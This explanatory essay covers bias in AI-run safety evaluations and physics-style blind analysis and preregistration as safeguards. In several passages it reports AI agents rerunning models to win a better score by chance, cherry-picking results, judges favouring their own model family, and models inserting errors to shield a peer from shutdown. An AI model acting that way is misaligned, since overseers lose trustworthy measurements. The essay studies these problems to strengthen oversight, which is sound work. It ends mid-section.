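# Blind analysis and preregistration as safeguards for AI-conducted safety evaluations

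## How AI systems conduct safety evaluations, and where bias can enter

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that could do harm, such as deceiving its users or helping somebody build a weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. At first people designed the tests and interpreted the results, but AI systems now do much of that work. Experimental scientists have long known that whoever makes a measurement can bias it, often without meaning to, and the same problem arises when AI systems conduct evaluations.

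Particle physicists and clinical researchers guard against bias mainly through blinding and preregistration. Blinding means withholding information that could bias someone's work. For example, a doctor who doesn't know which patients took the drug can't favor them when rating their recovery. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods, analysis and standard of success, with a timestamp, before the results exist or before anyone has seen them. Both practices were developed for human researchers. Whether they work as well for an AI depends on what the AI does in an evaluation and where it can bias the result.

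The system under test is the AI system whose safety the evaluation measures. The evaluator agent is the AI system that designs, runs, scores or interprets the evaluation. Here, "agent" means a language model that has tools and can take many steps without a person approving each one. A judge is a model that only scores individual outputs, and an evaluator agent may use one. Much of the literature uses "target" for the system under test and "auditor" or "investigator" for the agent that questions it.

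### An example: 500 coding tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new coding model, the candidate, conceals its own errors, for example by reporting that everything works when a test has failed. An evaluator agent gives the candidate 500 coding tasks and counts those in which it concealed an error. The candidate passes if its true rate of concealment is below 2 percent.

Because 500 tasks are only a sample, the rate at which a system conceals errors in them can differ from its true rate. A system that conceals errors in exactly 2 percent of all such tasks would produce ten concealments on average, but often fewer. If the rule were only that the observed rate must be under 2 percent, meaning nine concealments or fewer, this system would pass about 46 percent of the time. So a pass criterion, the rule by which the system under test passes or fails, has to specify a statistical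 test as well as a number. One conventional choice is to pass a system only if one with a true rate of 2 percent would produce so low a count less than 5 percent of the time. For 500 tasks, that means four concealments or fewer, and a system at exactly 2 percent would pass in about 2.8 percent of evaluations. This is a false pass, because the system's true rate is not below 2 percent.

Because the rule is this strict, a system with a true rate of 1 percent, well inside the limit, would score four or fewer in only about 44 percent of evaluations. It would score five, six or seven nearly as often, and the verdict would then depend on how one, two or three transcripts are read. Bias can change the verdict most easily in these near misses.

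False passes are a current concern. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a post on cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as what it later found. An evaluation can miss a problem because nobody wrote the right test, and Anthropic has since added tests that target these behaviours directly. A biased evaluator can also cause false passes, and adding tests does not correct the bias.

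### From choosing the behaviour to reporting the result

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, a common kind of evaluation, for comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides an evaluation into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division helps in tracing bias: choosing the behaviour, writing test scenarios, running the system under test, scoring, excluding bad runs, analysing, comparing with the pass criterion, and reporting.

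People still make most of the choices in designing safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source auditing tool, also called Petri, in which researchers decide what to test and write "seed instructions" that describe a scenario and a strategy in plain language. Anthropic found that models were weak at inventing strategies from scratch but good at turning one seed into many variants. More recent work leaves more of the design to AI agents. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers agent testing in general rather than safety in particular, a planning agent reads the source code of the system under test and the logs of its past runs, then picks two to four metrics, writes the scoring rubrics and designs the scenarios. This is sensible engineering, but the agent defines the measure after seeing the behaviour. For example, if the logs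 showed that the system's most common habit was leaving failing tests out of its summaries, the agent could define "concealment" in a way that excluded this.

Both people and AI systems write evaluation scenarios. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a comparison of 24 models, researchers generated scenarios with Petri and its sister tool Bloom, added handwritten ones, and had people review every generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit. Anthropic's broad audit relies more on human writing. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a secondary summary, it includes 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions.

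No team of people could hold that many conversations for each new model, so an AI does it. Petri's auditor model writes the instructions that the system under test receives, speaks as the user, makes up the output of the tools, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. It adapts as it goes, so it can explore more than a fixed script would, but it also has more discretion. Anthropic reported that early versions pushed some systems into misbehaviour and gave up on others after one refusal. In experiments on whistleblowing, the auditor asked questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test ended up measuring how well the system took hints. The grading instructions for auditors in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) lower the score of any auditor that nudges in this way. Nudging can also make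 a system look safer than it is. If the evaluator agent ended each of the 500 tasks by asking for a list of everything that went wrong, the candidate would probably conceal less, and no later step could recover how often it would have concealed problems unprompted.

Petri then passes each transcript to a judge, which by default scores it on 36 dimensions, including "user deception" and "self-preservation". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also separates investigation from scoring. Its investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model trained to have a hidden behaviour and ends with ten guesses at what the behaviour is. A separate classifier model decides whether any guess is right. The judge in the 500-task evaluation has a harder job, because it must decide whether there was an error, whether the candidate had noticed it, and whether the candidate's report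 left it out. If two of forty tests fail and the report says "most tests pass", the judge could treat the failures as either disclosed or omitted.

Some runs break for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being tested. When Anthropic first used Petri to compare 14 models, two of them, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, were accessed through an outside service and frequently failed to produce tool calls in the required format, which made their results harder to interpret. Someone has to decide whether such runs count. If a server times out halfway through a coding task and the candidate still reports success, the evaluator agent could justify classifying the run as either an infrastructure fault or a concealed failure.

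AI systems also help analyse evaluation results. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. It did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the tests for such goals ran on the same infrastructure.

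Comparing results with a pass criterion involves judgement, because someone has to set the cut-off. *Pressure Reveals Character* counts a score of 4 or more as a pass and checks that cut-off against human judgements. To confirm that their hidden behaviours had taken hold, Sheshadri and colleagues counted a behaviour as present if it scored 5 or more on a scale of 0 to 10. Both cut-offs are defensible, but moving either by a point would change the resulting rates.

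AI systems also take part in the reporting. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". The website All Things How reports that Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section for the earlier Opus 4.7 to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, and that the resulting review mentioned the time pressure behind the assessment.

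### Automated tools and researchers in 2026

These tools are now routine. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of how it tests whether models will sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Neutral ownership helps people trust the software, but it doesn't determine which company's model acts as the auditor.

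In Anthropic's August 2026 paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents to repair models, not just test them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten failures in small open models, such as deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, submitted it to a separate evaluator that ran a suite of benchmarks, and tried again. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

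People inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting each benchmark. They were less involved in the follow-up audits, which ran on Petri with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and tried to raise the Petri audit score of an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, so AI systems did both the research and the auditing. After about 60 hours the score had reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

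The same study shows how much a result can depend on the wording of a pass criterion. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that damaged a model's general abilities, but they counted damage only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on an ability benchmark fell entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as damage. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten reported methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. The 500-task criterion instead passes a candidate only on positive evidence that it is under the limit, so an inconclusive count is a fail.

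### Two routes for bias

Bias in an evaluation is error that consistently shifts results in one direction. The evaluator agent can reduce random error in the measured rate of concealment by running more tasks, but this does not reduce bias.

Bias can enter when the evaluator knows whose result it is. The evaluator agent and the candidate may come from the same developer, or the agent's instructions may mention that the release is due on Thursday. Bias can then affect every discretionary step above: how hard to press the candidate, how to read "most tests pass", and whether to believe there was a server fault. Because of this possibility, Anthropic rotated five models through the roles of auditor and judge in its first Petri comparison, and it found slight evidence that some judges favour their own model family.

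Bias can also enter when the evaluator chooses the analysis after seeing the result, even if it doesn't know which system it is testing. Suppose the judge flags six concealments in 500 tasks, and the limit is four. The agent rereads the six transcripts and drops two, one because a server timed out and the other because the summary was ambiguous. That leaves four concealments in 498 tasks, which is a pass. Rereading the transcripts is reasonable, and each exclusion may be defensible on its own. But the agent never reread the 494 transcripts that counted in the candidate's favour, and it would not have reread the flagged ones if there had been only four.

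Repeating the whole evaluation is a cruder version of the same thing. A system at exactly 2 percent has a 2.8 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 13 percent chance of passing at least one of five. Chen and colleagues found their agents doing this. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method, so the damage in this case was small. Anthropic's summary of the work mentions that Claude had cherry-picked results before.

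Blinding removes anything that identifies the candidate from what the judge sees, so the judge cannot favour it by name. The same principle applies to other information that could sway a score. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, explains that a judge should not see a scenario's expected outcome because it would then grade against that outcome instead of the record.

Preregistration guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The plan for the 500 tasks would fix the rubric, the rule for excluding runs, the number of repeats and the limit of four before the candidate saw its first task. Chen and colleagues similarly required each agent to write a short paper on its method, without results, which the system froze before returning any score. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but it does not by itself limit how many times the agent submits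 the method.

Blind analysis and preregistration cannot substitute for each other. A judge that knows which system it is grading can apply a preregistered rubric leniently, and blinding does not prevent an agent from excluding two of six transcripts.

Physicists use a third practice, blind analysis, which also guards against choosing the analysis to suit the result. The analyst completes and freezes the analysis before seeing the result. In the example, the evaluator agent would settle the exclusions and the statistics with the judge's verdicts masked, and only then learn the count. Unlike a plan written in advance, this leaves the agent free to deal with unforeseen problems, such as a broken server or a malformed task, because it can't tell which decisions help the candidate. The protection fails if the agent can work out the count for itself, which it may be able to do if it can read all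 500 transcripts.

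## How knowing which system is under test can bias an AI evaluator

Suppose the judge in the 500-task evaluation accepts a report saying "most tests pass" as honest when it believes its own developer's model wrote it, but calls the same report a concealment when it believes a competitor's model did. This is identity-dependent bias, in which the system's identity changes the result although its behaviour stays the same. Blinding can correct only this kind of error, so a judge that misreads the report no matter who wrote it will still misread it after the names are removed.

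The most studied form is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. A model sometimes helps evaluate itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models carried out much of Opus 4.6's evaluation. Self-preference may also matter when a laboratory's current model tests its successor, because the two can be closely related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats two models as related if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family. A successor may be both derived from its evaluator and in the same family.

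Family favouritism, or leniency towards models from the same line, is the form of bias that applies most directly. Favouritism towards a developer could in principle be different, because an evaluator might trust a model because of the company that built it, even if the evaluator and the model had little in common technically.

An evaluator might also favour AI systems in general, which would be the hardest form of bias to notice. Rotating judges from different companies exposes any favouritism towards their own model families, because their verdicts will differ. But if all the judges are lenient towards AI, they will agree, and a candidate that should fail the 2 percent limit could pass with every one of them.

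An AI judge that knows a system's name may interpret an ambiguous report favorably because the system's developer is known for caution. A successor released under the same name could benefit from that reputation before anyone has tested it.

### Self-preference and the dispute over its size

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng suggested in 2024 that AI judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had models judge summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at picking out its own summaries, the more it preferred them. If recognition causes the preference, hiding the author's name helps only when the judge can't identify the author from the text.

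Early studies measured self-preference by how much higher a judge scored its own outputs than other models' outputs. The resulting figures varied widely. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct judges' biases, compared several judges on the same questions and found that some overrated their own answers by as much as 90 percent relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38 percent. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pointed out that a judge should score its own answers higher if they are better. It therefore compared each judge's score for its own answer with a "gold judgment", a proxy for the answer's true quality.

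*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that remains after that correction. When a judge has to choose between its own wrong answer to a maths question, for example, and a correct one, it may not know which is right, because it couldn't solve the problem itself. It may then pick its own answer about half the time, and earlier studies counted every such pick as bias.

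Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. There is no longer a "self" to prefer, but the question is just as hard. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

*P*(judge picks its own inferior answer) − *P*(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

If a judge picks its own wrong answers 50 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers 48 percent of the time, only 2 percentage points are self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons in reproductions of four earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and the results of about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 work, the bias changed sign. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 47 percent of the time on one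 of the two datasets, but it chose other models' inferior summaries more often.

| Judge and test | Picked its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
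| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The average reduction of 89.6 percent masks judges with a substantial remaining self-preference bias. Cases where the corrected value fell below zero count as reductions of more than 100 percent, which raises the average. In the Qwen2.5 family, the bias on MMLU grows steadily with the size of the judge. This matters because a laboratory is likely to use a capable model as its evaluator, although the figures for the largest judges rest on only 50 to 70 cases each because those judges got few questions wrong. Roytburg and colleagues tested none of the frontier models of 2026.

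Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a setting closer to the 500-task evaluation. The judges gave a yes or no verdict on specific criteria instead of choosing the better of two answers. In one experiment they predicted whether a program would pass each of a set of tests, and running the program showed whether they were right. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was GPT-5's own rather than an unrelated model's. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. On simple instructions such as "no commas", neither model showed a statistically clear bias.

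A ratio of 20 may be less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5's error rate on its own programs can't exceed 100 percent, so it wrongly passed at most 5 percent of the failed tests from unrelated models. A model that writes a faulty program because it misunderstood the problem will also probably misunderstand it as a judge. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This check accounts for problems that confuse every judge, but not for a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5. Substituting another model's wrong answer would help to isolate that effect.

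The bias was smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. Measured against a panel of five other judges, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. The excess was 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two Llama judges showed no clear self-preference.

### Favouring one's own family

Pombal and colleagues also report that Gemma judges overrate other Gemma models on HealthBench, especially the small Gemma 4B. But in their results, Gemma 27B overrated Gemma 4B by 4.4 points, and two Qwen judges overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9. AI judges may therefore favor something about Gemma 4B's answers, whether or not they belong to the same model family.

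*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two explanations. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers. The obvious measure of favouritism, whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others, mostly captured answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

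Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether a family's answers get more support from its own judge than from the other three. Yi's answers received 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the rest. Qwen's received 62.0 percent from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the rest. The bias was therefore 7.6 points for both. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and averaged 6.7 across the four families.

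As an independent check on quality, people compared a subset of the answers without knowing their source. Adjusting for their judgments did not shrink the bias, but they often disagreed with each other, so the adjustment could have missed small differences in quality. The experiment also used older models and didn't include code or other tasks with checkable answers.

Familiarity seems to explain part of this favouritism. Answers from a judge's own family were roughly twice as predictable per token as answers from other families, based on the probabilities the judge assigned to the text. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism, since some other feature of the text could make it both predictable and appealing. But if familiarity is the cause, evaluators would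 have to remove stylistic cues from transcripts as well as the model's name.

Earlier evidence from commercial models is consistent with this. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. They then estimated how much each judge model raised its scores for its own answers and for those of other models in its family, after adjusting for the human ratings and the judge's general leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and their family's, while one small Llama model scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

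The favouritism may also extend across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly 9 judges and 39 other models answered hard questions. According to Awuni and colleagues' summary, the judges favoured models similar to themselves. A laboratory that uses a rival's model as the judge may therefore get less independence than it expects.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, found that scores shifted only slightly when a Claude model replaced a Gemini model as the annotator. The measured strength of traits fell by 0.025 on average for Gemini models and rose by 0.016 for Claude models. However, these scores describe personality, and a higher or lower score doesn't mean a model is better or safer.

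### Changing the name and keeping the text

The cleanest way to test how knowing the author affects an evaluator is to change only the name on the text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write ten short blog posts each. The same three models then chose the best post on each topic, first without names, then with the true names, and then with two sets of false names.

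When the posts carried no names, each model chose its own post between 45 and 50 percent of the time. With true names, Claude's choice of its own posts rose from 47 to 60 percent, but Gemini's fell from 45 to 11 percent. Claude chose its own posts only 18 percent of the time when they carried Gemini's name. Gemini judged posts much more harshly when it learned that it had written them, which shows why reputation needs to be separated from self-preference. The sample was small, at thirty blog posts, and the size of the effect depended on the question. Votes for the best post moved by up to 50 points, while ratings of specific qualities such as coherence moved by 12 at most. A narrow rubric may therefore reduce the influence of names.

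Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used no model names, to exclude the effect of reputation, and chose material without a writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then judged the sets on a 7-point scale.

Chae and colleagues found no detectable self-preference when the judges didn't know who had made a set. Their estimate was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero, after they allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. They left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets, giving at least 81 percent of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring scores. Before these adjustments, several judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than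 the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

They then matched sets of similar quality and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, while their actual source had no detectable effect. All ten judges favored sets labeled as their own, though in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for those sets, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets attributed to another model. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the label shifted overall scores by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

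A successor doesn't clearly fit either label. If an evaluator agent learns that the candidate is its own next version, it might treat the candidate as its own work or as another model's. Chae and colleagues didn't test this case.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on self-preference in decision tasks. For the later card on Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that card, reports a difference of under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger one for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about the label's effect on the stronger models, but they may either have no favouritism or recognise Claude's writing without being told. An average can also hide larger shifts in ambiguous transcripts, where a near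 miss turns into a pass.

### Leniency towards AI systems in general

Little evidence exists on whether evaluators favour AI in general, and what exists suggests that they favour humans instead. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred text labelled as an expert's, followed by text labelled as a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. But the study compared authorship labels, and a judge that prefers human writing could still excuse an AI system's misconduct.

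Models may also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, reports that models introduced errors into their responses to save another model from shutdown. An evaluator could do the same by inflating a score. The scenarios were artificial because researchers gave the models a history of dealings with the other model, so the results don't establish how an evaluator would grade a peer in ordinary use. Deliberate distortion is also a different problem from bias.

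### What a bias of this size does to a verdict

In the best-controlled comparisons, family favouritism was 3 to 8 points in older open models, and self-preference ranged from below zero to a little over 20 points, depending on the judge and the task. These experiments measured choices between answers, and none measured how many concealed errors a judge overlooks because it favours the system that concealed them.

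If the judge overlooks one concealment in ten, a candidate whose concealment rate is exactly at the 2 percent limit has a 5.3 percent chance of a false pass in the 500-task evaluation, up from 2.8 percent. If the judge overlooks one in five, the chance rises to 9.8 percent. A candidate at twice the limit would still almost always fail.

All of these experiments also gave the judge finished material to assess, so they don't measure whether an evaluator agent probes a related model less thoroughly. They also don't separate bias toward a developer from familiarity with its models. To do that, researchers would have to tell an evaluator that its own developer had built an unfamiliar model and see whether the score changed.

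## Blind analysis in particle physics and its counterpart in an evaluation

Blind analysis hides the result until the analysis is frozen, so the analyst cannot steer the result while watching it develop. Hiding only the system's name does not prevent this, because the analyst can still see the result. Physicists have developed several methods of blind analysis.

An early example comes from the 1930s, when F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. As Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, the calculated ratio depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees. He measured the angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then he couldn't calculate the ratio, so he couldn't tell whether a correction moved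 it towards the value he expected.

Luis Alvarez brought blind analysis into particle physics after another group claimed to have found free quarks (quarks otherwise appear only inside larger particles). According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (Lyons, 2016), Alvarez noticed that the group was making several corrections to its raw data and choosing which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. This doesn't prove that bias produced the original claim. An evaluator agent makes the same kinds of choices when it corrects or excludes data.

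Roodman explains how honest physicists can bias a result through such choices. Often a range of thresholds for accepting data works equally well, but each gives a slightly different answer. A physicist who can see the answers while choosing a threshold may shift the result by about as much as its statistical uncertainty. For a system at the 2 percent limit, the number of concealments in 500 tasks typically varies by about three in either direction, and a shift of three would turn seven concealments into four. Physicists may also stop looking for mistakes once the answer agrees with earlier work. Roodman points to measurements of B meson lifetimes whose close agreement would occur by chance only 1.5 percent of the time.

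He also acknowledges that nobody can quantify this bias, so the case for blinding rests largely on reasoning and on suspicious episodes. AI evaluators would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run the same agent many times on the same transcripts, show it the running count in only half of the runs, and compare the verdicts.

### The hidden signal box

The hidden signal box suits searches for rare events when physicists know in advance where the events would appear. In one experiment, physicists looked for kaons, which are short-lived particles, decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay that the standard model of particle physics did not predict. Any such decays would have clustered in a small region of a plot of two measured quantities. The physicists hid the contents of that region until they had fixed their selection rules and estimated how many ordinary events would fall inside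 it. Then they "opened the box" and counted the events in the region.

Physicists tune a blind analysis on data other than the hidden data. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) describes control samples, in which the signal is absent or very rare, and "standard candles", known signals that a working analysis should find.

In the 500-task evaluation, the box would contain the judge's scores on the target tasks. The evaluator agent would tune its pipeline on separate control tasks. In some of these, every test passes, so the system has no failure to conceal and any flag is a false alarm. Others are old transcripts in which people have confirmed a concealment.

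Suppose the judge flags 6 of 200 control transcripts that contain nothing to conceal. At that 3 percent rate, it would flag about 15 of the 500 target transcripts even if the candidate were perfectly honest, and the candidate would fail. Before seeing the target results, the agent can rewrite the rubric until the judge raises almost no false alarms and still catches the confirmed concealments. If the agent made the same changes after seeing 15 flags against the candidate, they would be hard to distinguish from leniency.

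Physicists usually make the box somewhat larger than the region they finally count, so that they can set the region's boundary without seeing what lies just outside it. In the evaluation, the boundary cases are timeouts and ambiguous summaries, so the pipeline should hide all the target transcripts, including those the agent might exclude. The agent could still set a rule for timeouts using server logs that don't show what the candidate reported.

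Control tasks are an imperfect substitute for the target tasks. A transcript in which every test passed is easier to judge than one in which two of forty failed, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on the target tasks. The confirmed concealments also come from older systems, and a new model may conceal errors in ways those systems did not.

### The hidden offset

A box doesn't help when physicists want to measure a quantity precisely, because they need all the data to do it. Instead, they can add a secret number to the answer. The KTeV experiment used this method to measure a very small effect in kaon decays. Its software displayed only a disguised result:

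hidden value = *s* × true value + *C*

Here *C* is a random constant and *s* is randomly either 1 or −1, and both were kept secret. The physicists could see how much the result moved when they changed the analysis, but not whether it had gone up or down. They unblinded the result a week before announcing it.

An evaluator could use the same method to compare the candidate with a reference, such as the developer's previous model. Suppose both attempt the 500 tasks, and the judge finds 6 concealments by the candidate (1.2 percent) and 15 by the reference (3.0 percent). The true difference, candidate minus reference, is −1.8 percentage points. If a separate program has drawn *C* = 4.3 and *s* = −1, the evaluator agent sees −1 × (−1.8) + 4.3 = 6.1.

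The agent then considers a rule that excludes runs with server timeouts. If the rule removes two of the candidate's six flagged runs and no others, the candidate's rate falls to 4 in 498, or 0.8 percent.

| | Before the exclusions | After the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Displayed with the offset only | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Displayed with the offset and reversed sign | 6.1 | 6.5 |

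The agent learns that the rule changes the result by 0.4 points, so the rule needs a good justification. But the agent can't tell which system the rule helps. If only the offset were used, the agent would see the number fall and know that the rule favoured the candidate.

The range of offsets has to be wide enough to hide the answer. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment in which physicists chose a range larger than the precision they were aiming for, but small enough not to disturb the apparatus. In the evaluation, an offset of at most 0.1 points would hide almost nothing, while a range of ten points either way would hide any plausible difference.

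Other figures can also reveal the hidden result. The BABAR collaboration hid the size of an asymmetry between matter and antimatter, and it also altered a plot on which anyone could have estimated that size by comparing two curves. In the evaluation, the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, can reveal the result in a similar way. If the agent knows that the reference's rate is 3.0 percent, it can infer from a standard error of 0.91 percentage points for the difference that the candidate concealed six errors, because five would give 0.88 and seven would give 0.93. The pipeline would have to hide the standard error too, or calculate it from an assumed rate.

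Junk and Lyons note that physicists do not use hidden offsets for significance tests. The pass criterion of four concealments or fewer is such a test, and a verdict based on a shifted number would be meaningless. The box is therefore better suited to the pass-or-fail decision, and the offset to estimating how much the candidate has improved.

Offsets also let several teams check each other's work while they are all still blind. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, had five analysis groups measure how fast the spin of muons (heavier relatives of electrons) rotates in a magnetic field. Each group had its own secret offset. Physicists outside the collaboration had also set the experiment's clock slightly wrong, by an amount only they knew.

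Near the end, all five groups switched to a common secret offset, which let them compare results without learning the answer. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that contributed to the final average. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion, compared with a total uncertainty of 139 parts per billion for the new data. Several evaluator agents could compare their blinded results on one set of transcripts in the same way, although their agreement would be weaker evidence if they were copies of one model and shared its mistakes.

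### The discarded sample

When researchers can't design a good analysis without studying the signal itself, they can tune the analysis on a small part of the real data, freeze it, and apply it to the rest. Roodman suggests this for measurements of how often a particle decays in a particular way. The sample size is a compromise, because a small sample may not reveal problems with the analysis and a large one defeats the purpose of blinding.

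Physicists differ on whether the tuning data can count towards the result. Roodman describes applying the frozen method to the full data set, as does the experimental proposal *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021). Junk and Lyons, however, call an analysis fully blind only if it leaves out the tuning data.

The stricter rule is better for safety evaluations. Suppose the judge flags two concealments in 50 pilot runs, and the evaluator agent then chooses a rubric under which neither counts. If the pilot runs are included in the results, the candidate starts with 50 tasks and no concealments, partly because the agent fitted the rubric to those transcripts.

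But leaving them out weakens the test if the pilot runs come from the original 500 tasks. With 450 tasks, a system at the 2 percent limit would have a 5.3 percent chance of scoring four or fewer, so the maximum passing score has to drop to three to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent. A system with a true rate of 1 percent would then pass only about 34 percent of the time, down from 44 percent. Physicists often have to accept such a loss because beam time is expensive, but an evaluator can usually write 50 extra tasks for the pilot and keep all 500 for the result.

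### Comparing two nearly identical systems

The STAR collaboration faced a problem much like comparing a candidate with its predecessor. To test whether strong magnetic fields separate electric charges in nuclear collisions, it compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei. Each nucleus has 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium has four more protons, which produce a stronger field. The physicists expected the measured signals to differ by only about 3 percent.

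*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-stage procedure. Analysts first tuned their code on files that mixed the two kinds of collision. They then received files that each contained one kind under a disguised label. These files were large enough for analysts to detect equipment faults but too small for them to tell which kind was which, and at this stage they could change the code only to correct for conditions in individual runs. Finally, they ran the frozen code on the full, labelled data.

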